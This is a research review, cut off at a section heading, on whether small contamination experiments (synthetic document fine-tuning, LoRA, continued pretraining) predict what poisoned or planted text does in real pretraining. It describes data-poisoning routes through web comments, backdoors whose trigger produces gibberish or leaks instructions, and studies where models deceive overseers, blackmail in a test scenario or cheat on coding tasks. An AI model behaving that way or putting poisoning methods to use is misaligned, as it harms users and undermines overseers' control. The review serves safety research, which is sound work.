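# Do simulated contamination studies predict what real pretraining does to a language model?

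## What simulated contamination studies do and what they stand in for

A large language model learns nearly all of its knowledge and habits from text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Some of that text is false, some would help a person do serious harm, and some may come from people who hope to change how future models behave. In a simulated contamination study, researchers train a model on planted text of these kinds to learn what the same text would do in a real training corpus.

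A simulated contamination study is usually small, using perhaps a few thousand documents and a model that someone else has already trained. It serves as a proxy for real pretraining, which is what researchers want to understand. It is hard to establish whether a result carries over to real pretraining, because few researchers can afford to run both.

### The stages of training

Training means adjusting a network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, and it starts with the weights at random values. The network receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This repeats with each new batch of text, and no step marks sentences as true or false.

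Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained two open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a newer open family. Its largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and four of the smaller ones on 22 trillion.

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected mixture of data. The Olmo team used 100 billion tokens for this stage, then another 50 or 100 billion from long documents. The largest K2 model was trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens across both steps. Developers now use mid-training to introduce material that used to come later, such as instructions, worked reasoning and records of software agents carrying out tasks.

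Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to a good outcome. It is short compared with pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the number used in pretraining.

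### How unwanted text gets in

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages that grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Software then extracts the text from each page, and filters discard duplicates, spam and poor writing.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds that one cheap method of attack, posting comments on other people's websites, would get text into a training corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. When they swapped planted text into those comments (offline, so as not to pollute anything), 71.9% of it survived text extraction, and 5.5% of what remained survived the filters. Together, these figures give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up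 in the corpus. That chance is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 corpus. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of planted claims.

Propaganda already travels this route. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab reported, in DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), that Common Crawl held 37 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a widely used pair of corpora that had already gone through filtering. (Plenty of state-media output is accurate, so this is a count of exposure and not of falsehoods.)

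A page's presence in an archive is weak evidence that it affected a model. DFRLab got Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to complete one article from the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but could extract nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit of four chatbots, found that only 21 of 416 answers supported Kremlin disinformation. It attributed those mostly to topics with few credible sources, and found little sign of successful manipulation. Researchers can vary what goes into a model in a contamination experiment, but not in audits of finished products such as these.

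The experiments deal with three contaminants. The simplest is false claims in the corpus, which the model might repeat or reason from. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. An attacker might want a model that works normally but produces gibberish or leaks its confidential instructions when the input contains a certain string. Ordinary testing would miss this because testers do not know the string.

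Dangerous knowledge differs because nobody needs to plant it. Accurate virology papers are on the web for good reasons, and some of what they contain could help a person build a weapon. So researchers tend to ask what a model would be like without the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for instance, used a language model to label documents for knowledge related to biological threats, as part of an effort to filter such text out before pretraining. To simulate this kind of contamination, researchers take a model that lacks the knowledge and train it on the material afterwards.

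### Why researchers simulate, and with what

The obvious experiment is to pretrain two models that differ only in the planted documents. Ettinger and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 specialised processors, which comes to $2.75 million at two dollars per processor-hour. At that rate, testing three levels of contamination, with three runs of each to average out chance, would cost roughly $25 million and answer one question about one kind of document. Post-training would add to the cost. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change to the pretraining corpus must be followed by a full round of post-training before anyone can see how it affects the assistant that people will use.

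Researchers therefore settle for proxies, which differ a good deal in how closely they resemble the target.

Training a finished model with LoRA is the farthest from real pretraining. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, which takes less compute than training all the weights. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a typical recent example, trains a LoRA correction to Qwen3.5-27B in one pass over LLM-written documents. It uses synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which a language model writes many documents that all support a chosen claim and another model trains on them as if they were extra pretraining text. Nutter and colleagues call SDF the standard tool for deliberately setting a model's beliefs, and say that researchers commonly apply it to a model that has already been through post-training.

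Full fine-tuning is a step closer to pretraining because every weight can change, but it still starts from a finished model and trains it on narrow data. It also differs from pretraining in who could tamper with it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that attacks on the later stages of training assume access that ordinary web users lack, whereas anyone can put text where a crawler will find it.

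In continued pretraining, researchers take a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from partway through someone else's run and resume next-token training with planted documents mixed into ordinary text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, did this with Pythia, an open model of 6.9 billion parameters, starting from its halfway checkpoint. Pythia's makers had published the state of the training algorithm at each checkpoint, so the resumed run could follow the original procedure exactly. The resumed run still covers only a short part of pretraining, with the contamination concentrated in that part.

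Pretraining a small model from scratch avoids starting from an existing model, and the smallest runs now take relatively little compute. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 790 processor-hours for a model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 6,300 for one of 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, training 72 models with up to 13 billion parameters. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) saved compute by combining ten unrelated experiments in a single training run of 210 billion tokens, and checked that the experiments did not noticeably interfere with each other.

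The study closest to real pretraining would plant documents in a production-scale run and track their effects through every later stage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) urged developers to do this with harmless backdoors at several contamination rates. Only the developers can run such a study, and they would have to be willing to release a model with a known oddity.

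### What a proxy can and cannot establish

Social scientists have long worried about the same problem under the name of external validity, the degree to which a result found in one study also holds elsewhere. The usual definition, which EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* takes from a 2002 textbook, is whether a causal relationship still holds when the "persons, settings, treatments and outcomes" change. In a contamination study, the person is the model, the treatment is the planted text and how the model is exposed to it, the setting is the rest of the training, and the outcome is whatever test the researchers apply at the end. A LoRA experiment on a finished model may differ from pretraining in all four at once. External validity also depends on the target, since the same experiment could predict the effects of an attack on a company's fine-tuning data very well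 but those of an attack through the web poorly.

How much this weakens a study depends on the study's claim. The claim may be only that an effect can occur, or it may also cover the effect's direction (for example, that larger models are more vulnerable), its size, or the mechanism inside the network that produces it.

One case is enough to show that an effect can occur. If training on synthetic documents leads a model to assert and defend a false fact, then networks of this type can absorb such a claim from text alone, and a simulated study shows this as well as any other study could. Extending the result to real pretraining requires the further assumption that real pretraining supplies enough exposure.

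Nutter and colleagues imagine a model that SDF has taught to lie about one subject and that then lies about others. The lying might have spread because the model learned to lie or because SDF damaged the model, and the experiment alone can't show which. SDF can cause this kind of damage. After SDF on the finished version of Qwen3-14B, the model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from science fiction, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, although the training documents were unrelated to the company. When the researchers instead trained the earlier, pretrained checkpoint and added the resulting weight change to the finished model, the figure was 18%.

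A simulated study may get the direction of an effect wrong, because finding the direction means comparing two conditions, and the simulation may distort one more than the other. For example, earlier studies planted backdoors by fine-tuning and found that they survived safety training. Zhang and colleagues instead used pretraining to plant a backdoor meant to switch off a model's refusals, and it did not measurably persist through safety training. The backdoors and models also differed, so this isn't a clean test of timing, but a reader who had seen only the fine-tuning result would have guessed wrong about the pretraining one.

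Effect sizes are even less likely to hold across model scales. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. Before any fine-tuning, the bias was about equally strong at every scale. After identical instruction tuning, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of it and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. Using the smaller model's result to estimate the bias left in the larger one, which has eleven times as many parameters, would overstate it by a factor of more than two and a half. Production models are tens or hundreds of times larger still.

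Claims about mechanism are the hardest to support, because the same behaviour can have different causes inside two networks. Much of this work uses model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted or odd behaviour in order to study it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this training leaves traces in the network's internal signals even on unrelated text, and that mixing ordinary pretraining data into the training data mostly removes them. Part of what researchers see inside these models therefore comes from the narrowness of the training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that interpretability results depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe, and *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that fine-tuned organisms often contradict themselves,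 whereas frontier models rarely do.

### Two published designs side by side

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), a common proxy for pretraining, exposes a model to planted documents in a much more concentrated form than a pretraining run does. In its main runs, *Believe It or Not* (2025) used SDF to implant false facts with 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The model was fine-tuned on these documents alone, in a single pass of 5,000 updates with eight documents per update. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents scattered at random through its pretraining corpus.

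| | SDF on a finished model | Pretraining a 13B model from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents | 40,000 | 250 |
| Average tokens per document | about 500 | 1,680 |
| Planted tokens | 20 million | 420,000 |
| All tokens in the training run | 20 million | about 260 billion |
| Contamination rate, in tokens | 100% | 0.00016% |

The SDF set contains about 48 times as many planted tokens as the 250 documents (20 million divided by 420,000). If the whole set were mixed into the 260-billion-token corpus, it would make up only about 0.0077% of it. Diluting the set to the same share as the 250 documents would take about 12 trillion tokens of other text, roughly the size of a current pretraining corpus. Every update in the SDF run consists of planted material, while the pretraining run contains about one planted document per billion tokens.

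SDF sets vary in size. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per fact for its SDF models, and *Believe It or Not* found that false beliefs began to appear somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Even 1 million tokens is more than twice the 420,000 planted in the pretraining run. But one experiment planted a fact that the model should assert across many kinds of question, and the other planted a reflex to produce gibberish after a trigger, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning needs more text than pretraining. It does show that "the same documents, added to pretraining" is underspecified. The SDF design uses 160 times as many documents as the pretraining design, and its contamination rate is about 620,000 times as high, so a researcher who wants to generalise from one to the other has to say which of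 those differences is supposed to matter.

### The central doubt

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues objected to using fine-tuning as a proxy for pretraining. Two earlier studies had simulated poisoned pretraining by fine-tuning directly on the poisoned data, one of them with LoRA. Zhang and colleagues considered both studies valuable but believed that "pre-training dynamics from scratch may differ significantly from fine-tuning trained models". They did not compare the two methods on the same material, so their experiments don't show how large any difference is.

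They also applied the objection to their own work. Their models, with up to 7 billion parameters, did start from random weights, but trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full run they were imitating, and they called the result an approximation of industrial pretraining. Pretraining runs have since grown much longer. The 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* trained on about 22 trillion tokens, 220 times as many as their models did. The smallest model in that family, with 0.9 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens, about 19 times as many as Souly and colleagues used for their largest model.

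## Training late and densely versus meeting a text thinly during pretraining

Zhang and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning and pretraining have different dynamics. One difference, forgetting, is now fairly well measured. A fine-tuning experiment presents its planted documents together at the end of training, whereas pretraining would scatter them, with billions of tokens of unrelated text after each one. How well the experiment predicts pretraining depends largely on how much the model retains from each exposure after training on later text.

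### A jump, then a slow loss

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed pretraining OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family, to track how it learned individual facts. They started from checkpoints taken after roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and continued training on the original data with invented passages added to some batches. GPT-4 had written the passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so they could not have appeared in the earlier training data. Some passages appeared once, some ten times word for word, and some ten times in different wordings, with 100 updates between exposures. After each update, the researchers recorded the log probability that the model assigned to the correct endings of test sentences.

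An update on a passage raised the probability of its facts. The probability kept rising for a number of updates, because the training algorithm carries part of each adjustment into the next ones. (Bordt and Pawelczyk found the peak about 25 updates after exposure in their own run.) The probability then fell while the model trained on other text. The next exposure raised it again from whatever level remained, so a model retains a fact long-term only if exposures come often enough for the gains to exceed the losses.

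To describe the losses, Chang and colleagues defined a quantity R(t), the share of the total gain that remains t updates after the final peak. R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model is back where it was before it met the passage. Their forgetting relation is:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

Of the usual bases for the logarithm, only 10 fits the other figures they publish. The decay constant a is then the share of the gain that disappears each time the elapsed training grows tenfold, and it lay between 0.14 and 0.26 for the 7-billion-parameter model. At 0.25, a quarter of the gain goes between the 10th and the 100th update after the peak, and another quarter between the 100th and the 1,000th. Forgetting is therefore fast at first and slow later. (Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but a straight line against the logarithm of time is a logarithmic decline.)

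Passages repeated word for word produced larger jumps than paraphrased ones, but those jumps faded faster, and the two ended up about level. Jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model, but no larger at later checkpoints than at earlier ones. So a model already trained on a trillion tokens does not learn a new fact any more readily than it did earlier in training.

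If the line continues, R reaches zero after about 105 billion tokens for the repeated passages and 234 billion for memorised sentences from the paraphrased ones, starting from the middle checkpoint. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", an interval beyond which a recurring fact never accumulates, however long training goes on. This is a long extrapolation from about 1,500 updates, or 6 billion tokens, of observed forgetting, and they measured probabilities rather than the model's own answers. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest run arrived about once per billion tokens, much more often than either interval, though a backdoor may not fade the way a fact does.

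Later work mostly supports this picture. In *FOREVER* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model learning one task after another showed the same fast-then-slow pattern, forgetting old tasks about seven times as fast early on as later. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, even at early checkpoints. *LMEnt* (2025), however, found that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets. Its models acquired the most facts in the last stretch of training, even though each update moved the weights least then.

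### What changes when the planted documents come last

In Chang and colleagues' runs, about 400 million tokens separated one exposure from the next. The SDF design described earlier has no unrelated text between exposures to counteract their effect on the weights.

Small batches matter in themselves. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure generally produced a larger jump, but the model also forgot faster. The estimated point of complete loss for the repeated passages fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. (They also reset the training algorithm's internal state for this experiment, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

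The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, differs too. Pretraining raises it briefly at the start and then lowers it over the rest of the run. OLMo-7B's rate fell by almost two thirds between the first and the last of the three checkpoints. Chang and colleagues attributed the last checkpoint's slower forgetting to this drop, because the difference disappeared when they trained all three at the same constant rate. Fine-tuning starts a new schedule with its own peak, whatever rate the original run had reached. Researchers then usually test the model as soon as training stops, before it has forgotten much.

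The figures below are illustrative, not measured. Suppose each exposure adds one unit of log probability, and each unit fades separately by the relation above with a = 0.25. If fading begins one update after the exposure, each unit is gone after 10,000 updates. Every row assumes ten exposures to the fact.

| Schedule | Updates between each exposure and the test | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| One exposure every 10 updates, test soon after the last | 10 to 100 | 5.9 |
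| The same, then 1,000 updates on other text | 1,000 to 1,090 | 2.5 |
| The same, then 10,000 updates on other text | 10,000 or more | 0 |
| One exposure every 1,000 updates | 500 to 9,500 | 1.0 |
| One exposure every 10,000 updates | 5,000 to 95,000 | 0.1 |

If the model needs three units to state the fact, only the first schedule enables it to do so. The first row resembles a fine-tuning study and the last resembles thin contamination of a long run, but both use the same ten documents. Packing the exposures together helps only if the test comes soon afterward. After 10,000 further updates, the model retains less from the packed schedule than from exposures spaced 1,000 updates apart.

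### Recency against learning rate

The illustration leaves out the learning rate. In an ordinary run, the model has less time to forget a document that comes late, but it also trains on that document at a lower learning rate. These effects work against each other, and testing the final model alone can't separate them.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, examined intermediate checkpoints. They reran the official 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, during which the learning rate falls steadily to zero. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. For comparison, they used the run released by the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, which had the same data in the same order except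 for the inserted documents.

By the end of the stage, a single exposure had made a previously unseen document about 2% more probable per token, and the timing of the exposure hardly mattered. Early exposures had a larger initial effect, but the model forgot more of it. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates had gained 0.084 per token (in natural-log units) when first measured, and kept 21% of that gain. Documents inserted after update 20,000 gained 0.022 and kept 82%, so both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018. Banaei and colleagues warn that the two effects cancel only because of this particular schedule.

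Averaged over all insertion times, 68% of the gain remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Using the midpoint of each range, the loss is roughly 50 percentage points for each tenfold increase in time, about twice Chang and colleagues' steepest rate. This is a reason to doubt that a model can retain a fact across gaps of 100 billion tokens, although the two rates don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in model size, batch size and what they measured. The gain also grew in direct proportion to the number of copies, from one to 32, which fits the illustration's assumption that exposures add up.

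Scientific papers that the researchers held out of the training data also became more probable, by 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on so many other papers. Including a paper in the training data added only another 0.023. If a study compared a model before and after training on planted documents, with no matched documents held out, both gains would look like effects of the planted text.

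### Leaked benchmark questions

A small rise in probability may not change what a model does. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by checking whether models answered leaked benchmark questions correctly. They measured training length in multiples of the Chinchilla-optimal amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which an influential earlier study estimated to be the best use of compute. Developers now routinely train for much longer.

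In the main forgetting experiment, a model of 124 million parameters was trained on the leaked questions only during the stretch between one and two times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, with some repeated 144 times. Shortly afterwards, it answered them far better than comparable questions it had not seen. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean text, this advantage was gone at every level of repetition. The clean text had to be new, because when training instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, the advantage shrank but levelled off above zero.

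They then inserted four copies of each question into the training of an intermediate OLMo-7B checkpoint, which raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training time removed 87% of that gain. On two of the four benchmarks, the model was no longer measurably better than before the insertion, and on the other two it kept an advantage of about 2 points. Someone who tested the model right after the insertion, with most of the run still to come, would have overstated the final effect about eightfold.

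Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard feature of training that shrinks the weights slightly at every update. If the learning rate at update i is γᵢ and the decay setting is λ, the update multiplies the existing weights by (1 − γᵢλ). An old update's direct contribution is therefore multiplied by the product of all the later factors. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget even faster than this product falls, so they used the product as a rough upper limit on what remains. By this estimate, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training by the end, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. The calculation doesn't rule out every lasting effect, because early text also influences later updates.

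In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, confining inserted book passages, biographies and test questions to one part of the run. A model that met the insertions only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while one that met them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model that met them throughout. The first-quarter and last-quarter runs had the same density of insertions, so comparing them separates the effect of timing from that of density.

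However, spacing out the copies of a text seems to help a model remember it, sometimes more than recency does. In their evenly contaminated runs, Bordt and colleagues found the largest effect for questions whose copies happened to be spread most evenly, not for those whose copies fell mostly near the end. The last-quarter condition in *Hubble* packed the copies much more tightly than chance variation would, which may be why it favoured late exposure.

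In an older experiment, *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) inserted labelled test examples into different thirds of the pretraining of BERT, an early language model trained to fill in masked words, and then fine-tuned it on the same task. Early contamination gave it the largest advantage on the leaked examples, up to 17 percentage points, and late contamination gave none. Late contamination had more effect when the learning rate was constant, so part of the original pattern came from the learning rate falling during pretraining. The models were small and trained on only 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, and fine-tuning gave them a chance to use labels that they could not reproduce directly.

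### Moving documents about AI conduct to another stage

Some planted texts are meant to change how a model behaves, not just what it can recall. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They planted LLM-written articles, stories and papers in these runs. In each, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and either acts as its developers would want or does not.

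The synthetic documents were added to training in one of three ways. In the first, they made up about 1% of the tokens throughout, 5.5 billion in total. In the second, about 500 million tokens of them appeared only during mid-training, again at about 1%. In the third, the same 500 million tokens made up half of an extra billion-token stage at the end. The learning rate had reached zero before this stage and was raised back to three quarters of its pretraining peak.

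The test put the model in similar situations and offered it two actions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving its overseers, on the questions that the documents were written to match. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The second column of scores comes from tests without a system prompt.

| Documents and placement | Before post-training | After post-training |
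|---|---|---|
| No synthetic documents | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Misaligned AIs, mid-training only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Misaligned AIs, last billion tokens | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Aligned AIs, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Aligned AIs, mid-training only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Aligned AIs, last billion tokens | 0.9 | 15.2 |

Before post-training, documents had a larger effect the later they appeared in training. Misalignment documents spread throughout training raised the score by 6 points, while less than a tenth as much text, concentrated in the last billion tokens, raised it by 29.

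After post-training, the misalignment documents had opposite effects depending on when they appeared in training. The model trained on them at the end scored 11 points worse than the baseline, while the model trained on them throughout scored 8 points better. Testing only the late version would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for contamination of the whole corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress, but they did not test this. The alignment documents had an effect in the same direction in every case. They worked best after post-training when they had been present throughout, though that model had also been trained on eleven times as many of them.

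Each condition had only one training run, so some of these gaps may be noise. The fairest comparison is between the mid-training and end-stage results, because the amount of synthetic text is the same in both, but density and learning rate still change along with timing.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a stronger model and with more realistic evaluations. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, after standard pretraining. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the alignment documents and another on 340 million tokens of the misalignment documents, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through reasoning-focused supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

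The original finding held up on Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions. The model trained on alignment documents did best and the one trained on misalignment documents did worst, although all three models scored much higher than the originals and the gaps between them were smaller. The gap narrowed further on questions from a textbook that the documents did not directly cover.

The effect did not carry over to conversations or agentic tasks. On most of the chat tests, which covered behaviors such as deception and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, the two kinds of documents led to similar scores, and both models trained on them matched or beat the model trained on neither. On one test, the misalignment documents produced the better-behaved model. The agentic tests, which included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, showed no difference between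 the three models on average.

OpenAI calls its intervention mid-training, but the planted documents made up all of the data in that stage, so it resembles fine-tuning on a pretrained checkpoint. Dense, late exposure should have favoured a large effect, yet the effect did not extend far beyond the training material. This is fairly strong evidence against broad generalisation from these particular documents at this dose. It does not show what the documents would do if spread through pretraining, and the researchers note that placing them earlier might work better.

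### Moving an early update into a finished model

Testing an earlier placement properly would mean repeating post-training. Nutter and colleagues avoid that with the shortcut described earlier, which they call grafting: they add the weight change learned on the pretrained checkpoint to the finished model. If Δ is that change, the result is:

θ_grafted = θ_post-trained + Δ

This equals the pretrained weights plus the changes from training on the documents and from post-training. It would reproduce a real mid-training run exactly if post-training changed the weights in the same way whether or not the model had been trained on the documents first.

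To test how closely that holds, the researchers ran the real sequence for one behaviour, a tendency to bring up animal welfare. They trained Qwen3-14B's pretrained checkpoint on the documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. An LLM judge rated how strongly each model showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. A comparison model without the documents scored 29, and the mid-trained model scored 46. Training the finished model directly gave 66, and grafting gave 72.

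Both shortcuts thus more than doubled the effect. Grafting did much less unintended damage than direct training. On a test of grade-school mathematics, direct training cut the score from 82% to 3%, while grafting cut it to 65%. The mid-trained model scored 92%, so the shortcuts caused the loss, and the documents would not cause it in a normal pipeline.

Starting from a pretrained checkpoint seems to limit the damage. On the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the researchers trained separate updates at several stages and applied them to the final assistant. Updates from any post-training stage made the assistant's preferences much less consistent, but the update from before post-training did not.

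Grafting is biased toward larger effects because it adds the change after post-training, which therefore can't weaken it. This bias showed in a larger test, which used a 120-billion-parameter model that another group had mid-trained on documents describing the values it should hold. In a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, the mid-trained model never did so before post-training, while a comparison model did so 19% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the rates rose to 32.5% and 45%, so much of the benefit was lost. The grafted version blackmailed in 0.2% of cases. Nutter and colleagues therefore recommend grafting for finding the direction of an effect, not as a replacement for the real training run.

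How much of a text's effect post-training removes depends on the measure. Banaei and colleagues put their OLMo model through the full official post-training recipe, including reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average gain in document probability remained. A model can evidently still assign a text a higher probability after losing much of the behaviour the text encouraged.

### Which way a late experiment errs

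Experiments run late in training overstate effects mainly because they end too soon. Bordt and colleagues' 17-point gain mostly disappeared after a modest amount of further pretraining, and Nutter and colleagues found a similar inflation when no post-training followed the planted documents. High density and a fresh learning rate add to the overstatement by making the initial change larger. These biases matter most for thin, accidental contamination early in a long run, because the model then has the most time to forget it.

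Other features of these studies can make them understate the effects of pretraining. A study that continues an existing run near its end, on the original schedule, trains at a learning rate near zero, so each document affects the model much less than it would have earlier. Packing all the exposures into one short stage also loses the benefit of spacing, so a late study can understate the effect of a claim that recurs steadily throughout a corpus. Small batches speed up forgetting, so an experiment that uses them and then continues training to test persistence will tend to exaggerate how much the model forgets.

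Reducing every late-training result by the same proportion would not give reliable estimates for pretraining. For a fact that appears a few times and then never again, the late-training effect is probably an upper limit. Even that assumption is unsafe for text about how an AI should behave, because the effect of Tice and colleagues' misalignment documents reversed when the documents appeared throughout training instead of only at the end.

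## LoRA compared with training all the weights

Pretraining updates all of a model's weights, but many simulated contamination studies train only a LoRA correction, because this needs much less memory. If that correction can't store what a full update would, or stores it differently, a LoRA experiment may be misleading even about fine-tuning all the weights, let alone about pretraining.

### The size of the correction

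Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA replaces each chosen matrix W with

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, so the correction BA has the same shape as W. Training changes only B and A, the pair of thin matrices called the adapter. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. W can have a rank of up to 4,096, but BA has a rank of at most r, so people call r the adapter's rank. The constant α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

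At rank 16, B and A together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. At rank 64 they hold 524,288, or 3.1%. The correction can still change every entry of W, but not independently. A common variant, QLoRA, saves more memory by storing the fixed weights at low precision, typically four bits each.

### Learning less and forgetting less

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for comparing the two methods. It compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 by training Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, with the learning rate tuned for each method. The paper notes that most LoRA papers use ranks between 8 and 64.

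In continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning at every rank. The best LoRA adapter, at rank 256, solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems after 20 billion tokens. Full fine-tuning solved 21.8% after only 4 billion tokens and later reached 26.3%. In mathematics, LoRA peaked at 20.3% on a test of school word problems, compared with 29.3% for full fine-tuning.

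The gap mostly closed in instruction tuning, where the models made several passes over datasets of 73 million tokens of code and 103 million of mathematics. LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on code (49.8% against 49.7%) and nearly matched it on mathematics. The ranks researchers normally use still scored lower on code, with 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes.

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and the rank-256 LoRA model scored 61.7%. After training on mathematics, the scores were almost equal, at 61.3% and 61.6%. Full fine-tuning produced weight changes with a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter, which may explain part of the gap in learning between the two methods.

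LoRA and full fine-tuning also leave different structures in the weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares them using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one input pattern with one output pattern. The patterns are the part's singular vectors, and its singular value is the strength of the response. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest existing parts, while LoRA added strong new parts whose singular vectors resembled none in the original matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new parts intruder dimensions.

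Researchers tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix after training, changing nothing else. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, cutting these dimensions to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening parts of similar strength that came from pretraining made the model forget more. The intruder dimensions therefore caused much of the loss of general ability while contributing little to the new task.

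LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of these runs. The exceptions came at high learning rates, which produced many intruder dimensions, and when the researchers trained a small model on six tasks in a row. They merged each finished adapter into the weights before starting the next task, and the LoRA models lost the earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned one. A contamination study has a similar structure if it plants material with LoRA and then trains further to see whether the material lasts. Such a study may make the material look more fragile than it would be after full fine-tuning, although nobody has shown this for planted documents.

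### Does a synthetic corpus fit in an adapter?

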